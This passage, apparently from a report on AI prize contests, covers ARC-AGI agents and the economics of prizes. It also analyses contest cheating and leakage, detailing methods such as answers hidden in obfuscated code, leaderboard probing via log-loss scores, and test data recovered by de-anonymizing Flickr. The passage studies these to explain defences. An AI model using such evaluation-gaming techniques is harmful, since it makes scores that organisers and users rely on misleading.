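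The result also contradicts a forecast by the organisers, who wrote in January 2026 that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85%, but that reaching it efficiently still needed new scientific ideas. Eleven months later, four teams had reached 85% within Kaggle's limits. Judging by Frieder's account, a better open model and a lot of engineering were enough.

### Games without instructions

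ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026. At every step, the program receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal. It has to act to find out which shape it controls, what the other shapes do and what counts as winning.

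The score depends on how many actions the program takes on each level compared with people playing for the first time. A program that finishes every level but takes extra actions along the way will score less than 100%. Tufa Labs' winning score of 72.56% is therefore not the share of levels its program completed.

Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entry had nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that also has 96 GB of memory. It works roughly as a careful person would:

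1. The agent forms a guess about the rules and tests it with a short series of actions.
2. It writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts it might use again.
3. When the conversation gets too long for the model to hold, the agent continues from these files.

The model's parameters don't change in response to the games. This agent stores what it learns in files that a person could read, whereas the 2024 winners stored what they learned about a puzzle in the model. For its last three hours, the program switches to the parameters that Frieder had prepared in advance with reinforcement learning. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

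Other teams dealt with the memory problem differently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' paper on the games, describes a system by the company Symbolica in which a top-level agent leaves all the playing to other agents and receives short summaries from them, which keeps its own history small. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the 2026 paper track, instead gave the model a complete record of everything it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out a detail that matters in a later level.

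Exploration remains a weak point. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a working model of each game as a program, then uses that program to plan its actions. The agent could build useful models, but it was unreliable at deciding what to try next and at comparing rival explanations.

Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, winning it requires a score of 100%. A system gets that score only by playing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

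### Does a high score show fluid intelligence?

The organisers claim that ARC measures a core part of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems rather than draw on what one already knows.

Several features of the test make the claim plausible. The private puzzles have never been public, the programs run offline, and each puzzle has its own rule. Lucky guesses are practically impossible, since a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers. A program that solves 110 of 120 such puzzles must be working out rules from examples.

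It is harder to say how unfamiliar those rules are. ARC Prize's own report on 2025 presented evidence that models had learned the format. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the organisers gave it grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. These pairings are arbitrary, so the model had almost certainly learned from ARC data.

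The organisers call this a new form of overfitting that a private set does not prevent. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model that has seen enough public material can do unusually well on the private puzzles without having seen any of them. The organisers could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose or how much it raised scores.

Knowing that 3 stands for green can't help a solver much, because the colours rarely matter in themselves. It would be far more useful to know that ARC rules often involve falling, symmetry or filling enclosed spaces, since the solver would then know what to look for first. The evidence also concerns a closed Google model that could not enter the contest, but open-weight models learn from similar web data and have very likely learned the same things.

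Many entrants deliberately train their models on the ARC format. NVARC trained on huge numbers of artificial ARC puzzles, and Frieder's system used reinforcement learning on its own earlier runs. Both methods are allowed, but Chollet defined general intelligence by success on problems that a system's makers had not prepared it for. By that standard, the winning programs show that they can find new rules within a familiar kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a similar objection to Poetiq's system. Poetiq replied that its ARC solver was specialised but that the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

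The ARChitects' 2024 system lost 96% of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, while people on average lost only 21% of theirs, falling from 76% to 60%. This suggests that what the system had learned was much less flexible than a person's understanding of the same format.

Later systems' scores fell less from the older test to the newer one. *The ARC of Progress* compared seven systems that had taken both and found drops between 23% and 77%. The survey stresses that all seven did worse on the newer test, but people did too, and the smallest drop was close to the human one. A drop of that size may mean only that the newer puzzles are harder.

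*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a system that had never seen an ARC puzzle. Every puzzle supplies all the relevant information at the start, has one correct answer and asks for the simplest rule that fits. A program can therefore succeed by searching through combinations of operations, without exploring. Many real problems do require exploration. Someone trying to find out why a machine keeps breaking down, for example, must first decide what to measure.

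This objection limits what an ARC-AGI-2 score can show, but the score is still meaningful. Searching well among 100 million possible four-step rules is difficult, and the programs did it in about three minutes per puzzle.

The organisers could test directly for format overfitting by keeping the rules of the private puzzles and changing their appearance. They could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, use hexagonal cells or present the puzzles as strings of beads. If Chen's program still solved 90% of the puzzles after minor changes to its input software, familiarity with the format could not explain much of its score. A fall to 40% would suggest that familiarity explained a lot, provided that people found the new versions no harder.

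### Replacing the test

The organisers have replaced their test twice. They retired ARC-AGI-1 before anyone in the contest had reached 85%, but after OpenAI's closed o3 model had done strikingly well on it in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the puzzles harder and more even in difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games, because the organisers believed that models were overfitting to the format itself, which more puzzles of the same kind would not have fixed. The games also address the objection about exploration, since a program has to explore them to learn anything.

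ARC-AGI-3 also has public games, and teams can fit their systems too closely to them. *Executable World Models* acknowledges this risk for its own agent and states that only the private games can show whether the agent's tools work in general or have adapted to the public games.

Chollet thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, trying to write a new test whenever machines catch up is part of the measurement, though it may look like moving the goalposts. The position is reasonable, but it relies on the organisers to be good at inventing tests and to admit it when they fail. It also means that no single ARC score, even 100%, could show that a system has general intelligence.

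Offline contest entries are reaching high scores sooner on each new version of the test. ARC-AGI-1 went more than five years without one reaching 85%, and ARC-AGI-2 went about 20 months. An offline entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 within nine months of the test's launch. Faisal reports that the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

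## Cheating, data leakage and the checking of winners

ARC Prize required its 2026 entrants to publish their programs before they received their official scores. Organisers have adopted such rules because entrants have found many ways to score well without solving the task.

Some of these ways are fraud, in which an entrant breaks a rule and hides it. Others rely on leakage, which is usually the organiser's mistake, and using a leak may not break any rule. Both make a score misleading, but the threat of a ban deters only fraud, so the organiser has to find a leak to stop people using it.

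### Answers hidden in the program

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest to predict from a pet's listing how quickly someone would adopt it. The winning team, BestPetting, received $10,000. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the hidden answers, probably by copying them from PetFinder.my or Kaggle.

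They encoded the answers and stored them inside their program, which looked them up while appearing to make predictions. The lookups passed through many layers of functions with generic names such as "get_dict" and "process". To keep the score believable, they had the program use the true answer for only one pet in ten.

Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth while still at school, found the trick nine months after the contest closed. He had volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning programs on its website, so he had to understand how they worked. He calculated that BestPetting's program would have scored 0.4275 without the stolen answers and finished in about 100th place.

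In 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered most responsible, a Grandmaster, Kaggle's top rank. He lost his job at a software company that advertised its Grandmasters. He apologised, said he would return the money, and explained that he had cheated for ranking points.

Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Correcting one answer in ten removes about a tenth of the error, which should raise a score of 0.43 to only about 0.48. The 0.912 may refer to a different set of pets. If the real gain was closer to 0.05, a small amount of cheating was enough to move the team up about a hundred places.

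### Too many looks at the test

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each team could test its system on a set of hidden photographs up to twice a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, although the limit allowed about 48 in that period. The team made more than 40 of them in five days in March.

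The organisers explained that the extra submissions could let the team pick the luckiest of many similar versions and use the test results to decide what to work on next. The gain from luck was probably small because the test had 100,000 photographs. For a system with an error rate of 5%, chance would change the measured rate by about 0.07 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 independent versions would look about 0.19 points better than it was, and similar versions would gain less because they make mostly the same mistakes. The benefit of guiding the research with test results is harder to calculate and could have been larger.

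The organisers noticed the pattern on 14 May and asked Baidu not to enter for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. According to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*, the company then dismissed the scientist it held responsible.

Entrants still complain about this kind of abuse. *A reflection on leaderboard probing and final evaluation* (2026), an entrant's open letter about a $10,000 contest on predicting sunlight, describes cyberattacks and large-scale probing of the leaderboard. The contest closed in May, and the organisers were still reviewing code when the entrant wrote in June.

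### Working backwards from the score

A public score can reveal the answers if the organiser reports it too precisely. Whitehill demonstrated this in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), using a contest to classify medical images of the cervix.

The contest used log loss, a common score for predictions given as probabilities. If an entrant gives the correct category a probability p, the penalty is −ln p, and the score is the average penalty over all the images. An entrant can therefore choose probabilities so that each combination of correct answers would produce a different score. The reported score then shows which combination is right. Six images with three categories each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, few enough to distinguish using a score with several decimal places.

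Whitehill used 98 submissions to work out the categories of all 512 test images, without training a system to analyze any of them. He got a perfect score and tied with several others for fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard.

Kaggle had said that the first stage was mainly for information. It decided the prizes on a test set four times as large, which included the original 512 images. Whitehill knew the answers for those and assigned the three categories equal probabilities on the rest, which gave a log loss of 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. Equal probabilities on every image would have scored 1.10. Whitehill fell to 225th place, still ahead of more than 600 others, although some of them may have stopped taking part.

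The safest remedy, which Whitehill recommends, is to decide the final ranking only on questions that never affected a public score. Reporting scores only on a secret part of the test set is not enough, because a version of the attack works there too.

### Finding the test data on another website

In late 2010 Kaggle ran a contest to predict links in a social network. Entrants received a network of 1.1 million users, with random numbers in place of names, and a list of 8,960 possible links. Half of these were real links that the organisers had removed, and half were fake. During the contest, people on the forum learned that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

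Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how they won by copying part of Flickr's network themselves and matching it to the contest data. Narayanan had earlier helped to identify customers in the Netflix data, but that attack compared people's film ratings. This one used only the pattern of links:

1. The team started with the most popular users, who were easy to recognise. Of the 20 users with the most incoming links in each network, 18 were the same people. The team identified ten of them by comparing how much their followers overlapped.
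2. A program then matched other users through the people they were linked to. If a contest user and a Flickr user each had six neighbours who had already been matched, and five were the same, their similarity was 5/√(6 × 6), or 0.83. The program required at least 0.5, with four shared neighbours and a clear lead over the next candidate.
3. Each new match helped the program to find more. The first stage matched about 120,000 users, 99.3% of them correctly.

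The team could then look up many of the test links on Flickr. For the rest, it trained a conventional prediction program, partly on the answers it had recovered. The combined system had a 98.1% chance of ranking a random real link above a random fake one. The runners-up reached 96.9% by prediction alone. One of them, Will Cukierski, later joined Kaggle and co-wrote the paper that calls competitions the gold standard.

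The winners had contacted the organisers once they were clearly ahead and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and praised its novelty, so this was not fraud. But the winning score was a poor measure of how well the system could predict links, which the contest was meant to test. On the links it had to predict without looking them up, it scored only 88.1%, although these were harder than average.

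### Leaks that the organisers leave behind

Nobody has to copy a website if the contest files give away the answers. Sculley and colleagues list leaks from more than a decade of Kaggle contests, most of them too subtle for an organiser to notice by reading through the data:

- In a contest on detecting fraudulent clicks, events with the same timestamp were in a revealing order, with the positive cases after the negative ones.
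- In a contest on finding signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers created artificial signals and added them to real telescope recordings. Their software stored the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision, which slightly changed the averages. A program could use that difference without learning anything about signals.
- In a contest on ranking programs by speed, the organisers had shuffled two groups of data with the same random seed, so the order of one group helped to predict the other.
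- A research paper had already described the hidden test data for a contest on predicting laboratory earthquakes, including a graph and summary statistics. A few teams found it.

A medical image might also contain a circle that a doctor drew around a suspicious mole. In each of these cases, an entrant could benefit without cheating, and perhaps without knowing it, because a program trained to find useful patterns will also find these.

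Shared programs can spread a leak to hundreds of people. Kaggle encourages entrants to post notebooks, which combine code with an explanation. A post on the fast.ai forum, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, describes a contest run by the trading firm DRW. After malpractice came to light, the firm cancelled all submissions and released a new dataset. Soon 260 people had scores above 0.90 again, and the top score came from a public notebook that combined earlier submissions. The writer, an entrant, guessed that the original programs had used information from the future. People who copied the notebook may not have known where its score came from.

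### When organisers apply a rule too late

Some teams are disqualified over their training data rather than for stealing answers or exploiting a leak. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which offered $1 million in prizes for telling real videos from those in which software had altered someone's face. In June 2020, Facebook removed the top two of the 2,114 teams from the provisional ranking because of the extra data they had used for training.

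All Faces Are Real, the leading team in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, had collected faces from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), the rules allowed outside data if it was free to all entrants and the team announced it on the forum before the deadline. The team believed it had met these conditions. Facebook relied on separate rules about what winners had to document, and asked the team for permission from the people in the videos, whom the team had no way to identify.

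Facebook had good reason to care about consent. It had hired more than 3,500 actors for its own dataset, and each had agreed to take part. But entrants had pointed out the ambiguity while they still had time to choose other data. Selim Seferbekov, who eventually won, had asked about YouTube videos and received no answer for three months. The rules also allowed a team in a dispute to recover only its expenses, up to $10.

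Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) lists the team All Faces Are Real seventh, with a log loss of 0.445 against the winner's 0.428. This placing reflects how the organisers handled the rules more than it reflects the team's honesty. A 2023 contest on DrivenData was clearer from the start that leading entrants would have to certify in writing that they had permission to use all their outside data, and might have to prove it.

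### What each defence can catch

Organisers usually combine several defences. The table gives a rough judgement of how three of them would work against the problems above.

| Problem | Organiser runs the program offline | Final questions and answers appear after the deadline | Staff read the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers hidden in the program | Does not stop it | Stops it | May find it |
| Extra accounts | Does not stop it | Removes most of the benefit | Does not find it |
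| Answers inferred from scores | Makes it harder | Stops it | May find it |
| Test data matched to a website | Stops it if entrants never see the test data | Stops it | May find it |
| Revealing patterns in the data | Does not stop it | Does not stop it if new data has the same flaw | May find it |

Running each program on the organiser's computers stops people from answering the questions by hand or studying them in advance. Narayanan's team needed the list of test links, so it could not have won in the same way if the list had stayed secret.

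But even an offline program can contain stolen answers, which take up very little space. Each answer in the third AIMO round was a whole number from 0 to 99,999, which takes 16.6 bits, so all 50 would fit in 104 bytes. The model that Nitarach used took up about 75 GB, more than 700 million times as much, and anyone who obtained the answers could hide them in a file of that size.

Fresh questions, like the software faults that the Konwinski Prize collected after entries closed, are a much stronger defence. Sculley and colleagues also cite the WSDM Cup, where entrants predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The organisers tested the programs on conversations that took place after the deadline.

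A secret set provides less protection when the organiser reuses it every year. ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that its private set for ARC-AGI-1 had only 100 puzzles, had not changed since 2019 and had been used to score about 10,000 submissions. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

The Deepfake Detection Challenge used new videos for the final test, some from the internet and some with types of editing that were not in the public test. The best accuracy on the public test was 82.56%, but the first-place model scored only 65.18% on the final one. Meta reports that the five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) nevertheless found that good public scores tended to go with good final ones. Scores can agree broadly across 2,114 teams even when the order at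 the top changes. The fall in accuracy isn't evidence of cheating, because the final videos were deliberately harder.

Reading the code doesn't always reveal fraud. Nobody noticed the cheating in the PetFinder program until someone tried to use it. AI agents are making this kind of review harder. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how three agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments on the way to first place in a practice contest in March 2026. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 1,500 hours to read it all. Most of it was probably for experiments that the final entry didn't use, but the reviewer would still have to work out which parts mattered.

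AI can help with the reading, as OpenAI's tool for flagging suspicious entries did in Parameter Golf. But some kinds of cheating may leave no trace in the code. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that an entrant could recover some of the test answers, train a model on them and submit only the trained model. The Netflix Prize checked whether a team's code could reasonably have produced its predictions, and such an entry could have passed because the answers would have been part of the model's parameters. The researchers thought this most likely when an entrant needed only a small improvement to win. Today's models, with billions of parameters, have far more room for hidden answers than the ones they had in mind.

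An interview can test whether people understand the entry they submitted. According to ARC Prize's contest page, an early version of the 2026 terms for ARC-AGI-2 made first prize depend partly on an interview. A team that can't explain why its program works, or what happened when it tried other approaches, deserves a closer look. But someone who let AI agents write an honest entry might do badly in such an interview, and a skilled programmer who cheated might do well. PetFinder.my's founder described the members of BestPetting, the team caught cheating in its contest, as brilliant.

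### What winners have to publish

Publishing the winning method lets thousands of people look for problems the staff missed. The other entrants have the skill and motive to look carefully, and they can also build on the method. Organisers often call such publication "open source", but their requirements vary a lot.

| Contest | What a winner has to release | Who gets to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Code and a description of the method | Judges see the code, the public sees the description |
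| PetFinder | Code under an open-source licence | The host, and not necessarily the public |
| Hutter Prize | Code under an open-source licence | The public, at least 30 days before payment |
| AIMO Prize, 2024 | Code, methodology, data and model parameters | The public, as a condition of payment |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | The team's own code and methods, free of nearly all restrictions | The public, before official private scores |

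Minixhofer called the PetFinder rule a loophole that even hosts misunderstood. A licence covers what people may do with a program once they have it, but doesn't require the team to publish it. BestPetting could therefore satisfy the rule while only a few people saw its code. Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to require all solutions to be public.

ARC Prize requires a team to release its own work under terms such as CC0 or MIT-0. A team that uses CC0 gives up its copyright as far as the law allows, while one that uses MIT-0 keeps its copyright but lets anyone use the code for any purpose without naming the author. Software that the team took from others only needs a licence that permits public sharing, such as GPLv3, which requires people who distribute a modified version to share their code on the same terms. Few teams could enter without this exception, because they can't change the licence on somebody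 else's software.

The AIMO Prize's first-round terms asked for more material, naming the data and model parameters, while ARC Prize's general terms name code and methods and require the result to be reproducible. The difference matters when most of the work happens before the contest program starts. NVIDIA explains that the heavy reasoning behind NVARC, the 2025 ARC winner, would not fit within Kaggle's time limit, so the team did it beforehand, while creating artificial puzzles for training. With only the finished program, others could check its score but could not see whether those puzzles were fair or use them to train a better model.

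Publication has already helped later entrants. Case and Danger's program finished all 240 puzzles in under five minutes, which left nearly twelve hours of the time limit, so they could add NVARC's published program to their own. They too released their work under CC0.

### The price of openness: MindsAI

MindsAI had the best score in the 2024 ARC Prize but was ineligible for the score prizes because it kept its code private. The $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects.

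MindsAI's decision makes sense if the team expected its method to be worth more than $25,000. A company can't easily charge for a method that its competitors may copy without permission or credit. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their plans to work on its puzzles. It conceded that requiring open code did not suit such teams well, and promised to redesign its leaderboards to accommodate them.

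If the rule leads the most capable teams to stay away or keep their methods secret, the list of winners understates what people can do within the contest's limits. In 2024 this effect was small. The gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects was two percentage points on 100 puzzles, and several other teams published similar or competing ideas. The rule also let everyone use the ARChitects' code, which became the starting point for the next year's winner.

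Since 2025, ARC Prize has required teams to publish their work before they learn their scores. This has made the decision to publish harder, because a team might give away its work and then win nothing. MindsAI entered again in 2025 under this stricter rule and finished third. A larger prize might persuade more companies to accept the risk.

### Open programs on top of secret data

Faisal reports that all the winning solutions in the 2026 ARC Prize were open source and could run offline. That is useful, but "open source" can mean less for an AI system than for ordinary software.

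Frieder calls Qwen3.8-Flash-Next an open-source model, but "open-weight" is more precise because its developer has not released the full training data. With open-source software, anyone can read the source code, change it and build the program again. A language model's parameters are more like the finished program. People can run and adjust them, as Frieder did by deleting parts of Qwen and training what remained, but they can't rebuild the model without its training data and the details of how its developer used that data.

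An entrant can follow every publication rule and still not know what the underlying model was trained on. If the model's developer trained it on thousands of ARC-style puzzles, the contest score would partly reflect that training. If some test questions had leaked into the training data, the entrant might benefit without knowing it. Calling this cheating would be unfair, but the score would be as misleading as if the entrant had cheated.

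The AIMO Prize dealt with data leakage in its June 2026 contest by allowing only models with published training data. This makes the result much easier to trust, but it rules out most of the strongest open-weight models. An organiser that wants both strong models and reliable scores can instead use new questions, whose answers a model cannot have memorised, although the organiser still will not know how much the model was trained on similar ones.

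### What a rerun proves

An organiser can rerun a winner's program to confirm that the files are complete, that the program stays within the time limit and that the reported score was not a clerical error. This is worth doing because more than half of the software recipes in the LLM Efficiency Challenge failed to rebuild. Programs that choose words at random may not repeat their exact score, so the organiser has to allow for some variation.

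Rerunning a program on the same questions can't expose stolen answers. BestPetting's program would have looked up the same answers and produced the same winning score every time.

Training the system again from published data is a stronger check. If the new version scores about as well, the published data and method are probably enough to explain the result. The organisers of the LLM Efficiency Challenge did this for the leading entries, but repeated only the final day of training. They could not retrain Mistral or Llama 2 from the beginning, so any contamination in those models would have remained in the new versions.

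Another check is to run the unchanged program on new questions of the same kind. Chen's winning ARC entry solved the equivalent of about 110 of 120 puzzles. On 120 new puzzles of equal difficulty, it should usually score within about nine puzzles of that. A score below 100 would be hard to explain by luck and would justify an investigation.

Smaller frauds would be much harder to detect. If stolen answers raised a team's score by five percentage points, the team would gain six puzzles out of 120, which is within the normal variation between two sets. The same gain would have lifted the fifth-placed team in the 2024 ARC Prize to second.

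## Prize money, thresholds and unclaimed prizes

An organiser has to decide how much money to offer, and whether to pay for the best entry or only for one that reaches a target. These choices affect who enters, how hard they work, and what outsiders can conclude when nobody wins.

### Prizes, grants and patents

A sponsor can pay researchers in advance with a grant or promise them a prize for a result. Governments also encourage invention through patents, which give an inventor a temporary monopoly. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Brian Wright, 1983) compares these methods by what sponsors and researchers each know. With a grant, the sponsor chooses the researchers and can stop them from duplicating each other's work, but it has to know whom to choose. A prize suits a sponsor that can describe and check the result but doesn't know who can achieve it or how. A patent is useful when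 inventors can judge the value of an invention better than a sponsor can, because a patent holder's income depends on what buyers will pay. But the monopolist's high price keeps some people from using the invention.

Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998) proposes a way to get the advantages of a patent without the monopoly. The government would hold an auction to find out what a patent was worth, then usually buy it for more than that and let everyone use it. Occasionally it would sell the patent to the highest bidder, so that bidders had a reason to bid what they thought it was worth. Organisers of AI contests that require winners to publish their code also buy inventions for the public, but they have to guess the price in advance. In 2024 MindsAI kept its code private and gave up any ARC Prize money, apparently because it thought the prize was too small.

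Prizes suit most of the contests described so far because an organiser can score a program on hidden puzzles cheaply, and the best idea may come from someone unknown to grant committees. A patent would be a poor incentive, since hardly anyone would pay for a program that only solves ARC puzzles. The main drawback of a prize is that entrants duplicate each other's work, mostly at their own expense, because the losers are not paid.

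### How much work should a prize buy?

A simple model, usually named after the economist Gordon Tullock, treats a contest as a lottery in which every dollar of effort buys one ticket. If an entrant spends x and all the rivals together spend Y, the entrant wins a prize V with probability x/(x + Y). The expected profit is

Vx/(x + Y) − x

It is worth spending another dollar as long as it adds more than a dollar to the expected winnings. That stops being true when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equal entrants who all spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

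x = V(n − 1)/n²

Two entrants would each spend an amount equal to a quarter of the prize, or half in total. Ten would each spend 9%, or 90% in total. As more entrants join, each would spend less, but their total spending would approach the value of the prize.

In 2025 ARC Prize advertised $1 million in prizes: $700,000 for reaching 85%, $50,000 for the top scores, $75,000 for papers and $175,000 for prizes to be announced later. If 1,455 teams competed for a single prize of $1 million, the model predicts that each would spend about $690 and make an expected profit of 47 cents. But nobody reached 85%, so ARC Prize paid only $50,000 for scores. For a single prize of that size, the model predicts that each team would spend about $34, which is about 20 minutes of work for someone whose time is worth $100 an hour.

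Teams could not know in advance that no one would win the $700,000. If they thought it had a 5% chance of being won, the expected prize money for scores was $85,000, which would justify about $58 of effort per team.

ARC Prize counted 15,154 entries in 2025, more than ten per team. The free computing may have been worth more to entrants than the prize money. At up to $50 per entry, it could have totaled about $758,000, or 15 times what the top scorers received, although many entries probably failed early or finished well within the limit.

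Among other simplifications, the model assumes that people compete only for the prize and that all teams are equally good. In practice, a team with a real chance of winning has reason to spend far more than $34, and most others have reason to spend nothing.

### What else entrants want

Many people who register seem to be merely curious. ANP reports that the first AIMO round had 16,104 registrations but only 1,401 participants. It was the first competition for 392 of the participants, including 32 in the top 100. The contest attracted some capable newcomers, which is one of the best reasons to offer a prize instead of grants to established researchers.

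Others want recognition, and historical evidence suggests that this can matter more than cash. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions from 1839 to 1939, which offered nearly 2,000 awards and drew about 15,000 inventions. It compared the awards with the number of entries and patents for the same kinds of technology. Prizes attracted more entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents, and medals had a larger effect than money.

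Such a study can mislead if the society offers prizes for technologies that are already advancing quickly. The researchers therefore looked closely at years when the society chose its prize categories by a fixed rotation, and the effect on patents was especially clear in those years. But a medal for a plough was also an excellent advertisement, so manufacturers who wanted medals may still have wanted money. Similarly, Kaggle competitors who want a high rank may want the job it can lead to.

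The ARC Prize's history is only weak evidence about the effect of prize money. ARC Prize raised its grand prize from $600,000 to $700,000 in 2025, and the number of teams hardly changed. In 2026 it doubled the total on offer to $2 million, and the number of teams rose almost sixfold. The model would predict less effort per team in 2026, about $240 worth, yet the results were far better. The 2026 programme included a new contest, and entrants had better open-weight models and coding agents, so the money can't be given much of the credit.

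### Does a bigger crowd help?

In Tullock's model, an extra rival makes everyone else try less hard. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani tested this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011) by comparing results from 9,661 contests, with different numbers of competitors, on the programming site TopCoder. More rivals lowered the typical entrant's performance but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution.

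The second effect comes from having more attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 entries will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If the larger crowd discourages everyone enough to lower the mean by half a standard deviation, the best entry still improves by about half a standard deviation.

Boudreau and his co-authors found that extra attempts helped more when it was unclear which approach would work, while the loss of effort mattered more for predictable problems. This supports open entry for a contest like ARC, where researchers disagreed about the right method. The case for open entry is weaker when everyone knows what to do and the most careful competitor wins. The TopCoder contests were short and had small groups of competitors, so they are only a rough guide to a contest with thousands of teams that lasts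 for months.

Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall found in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021) that public leaderboards improved contest results on average, though they discouraged some entrants. A team that sees an unbeatable score may give up, but leaderboards apparently gave other entrants a reason to keep working. Lemus and Marshall used Kaggle records to model how entrants decide whether to continue, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. They also ran an experiment with students.

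According to ARC Prize, it also set aside $37,500 at the end of June and another $37,500 at the end of September for the best ARC-AGI-3 entries whose teams had already released their code. Together, these milestone prizes were worth as much as the awards for the final top scores. A team that accepted the money gave its rivals months to copy its work. ARC Prize gave the first milestone prize to Tufa Labs, whose program used a small open model to play the games by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs still won the final contest in November, so a team can publish early and still keep its lead.

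### Six thresholds

Each contest in the table below offered a large sum for reaching a fixed target. The table includes the AIMO Prize's progress rounds but not its $5 million grand prize, which has a different kind of target.

| Contest | Target | Best entry | Period open | Paid for reaching the target | Paid to the best entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | 10% lower error than Cinematch | 10.06% | 2006–2009 | $1 million | $100,000 in two progress prizes |
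| Heritage Health Prize | Error of 0.40 | About 0.46 | 2011–2013 | Nothing | $500,000, plus $230,000 during the contest |
| AIMO progress rounds | 47 out of 50 | 46 | 2024–2026, three rounds | Nothing | First prizes of about $131,000, $262,000 and $270,000 |
| Konwinski Prize | 90% | 7.5% of issues solved | 2024–2025, one round | Nothing | $50,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 85% | 91.25% | 2025–2026, two rounds | $150,000 | $325,000, plus $275,000 for a written account |
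| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 72.56% | 2026, one round | Nothing | $150,000, half of it during the contest |

Entrants reached only two of the six targets, but organisers paid something to the best entrants in every contest. This was sensible, because few teams would work for months towards a target that may be impossible without some reward for coming close.

### Setting a target before anyone knows what is possible

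A useful target is beyond current methods but close enough that people will work towards it. The organiser has to choose it before the contest shows what is possible, and this can go wrong, as it did with the Heritage Health Prize.

Heritage Provider Network, a Californian health-care company, ran a contest on Kaggle that offered $3 million for a program that could use patients' past insurance claims to predict how many days each would spend in hospital the following year. The score was like the Netflix Prize's RMSE, except that it compared the logarithms of one plus the number of days, so the difference between zero days and one counted as much as the difference between one and three.

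Giving every patient the same well-chosen prediction produced an error of about 0.49. The winning team, POWERDOT, reduced it to about 0.46 after two years of competition, less than a third of the way to the target of 0.40. Many hospital stays result from accidents or sudden illnesses that leave no trace in earlier claims. The organisers had also blurred the data to protect patients, for example by giving ages in ten-year bands. The target may have been unreachable with that information.

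Netflix set a better target, through either luck or a better sense of the problem. Teams took almost three years to reach the 10% target, but one got more than four-fifths of the way there in the first year, so entrants had reason to keep trying.

Other organisers set the threshold close to a perfect score, which leaves little room for faults in the test. If seven of the Konwinski Prize's 120 issues had unfair tests, as some in SWE-bench did, even a perfect programmer who tried them all would miss the 90% target, because failed attempts lose points.

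To be likely to reach a high target on a small test, a program also needs a long-run accuracy above that target. In its first round, the AIMO Prize required at least 47 correct answers out of 50 on both the public and the private test sets. If results on different problems are independent, a program that solves 94% of such problems in the long run (47 out of 50) has a 65% chance of reaching 47 on one set, but only a 42% chance of doing so on both. It would need to solve about 97% to have a 90% chance of winning the money.

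The AIMO organisers also made their target harder to reach by keeping the required score at 47 while setting more difficult problems. A program that scored 46 in 2026 would probably have reached 47 on the school-level problems of 2024. The prize money grew from about $794,000 in the first round to $1,589,248 in the third, according to the figure Deleted User 968128 posted on the Lean forum.

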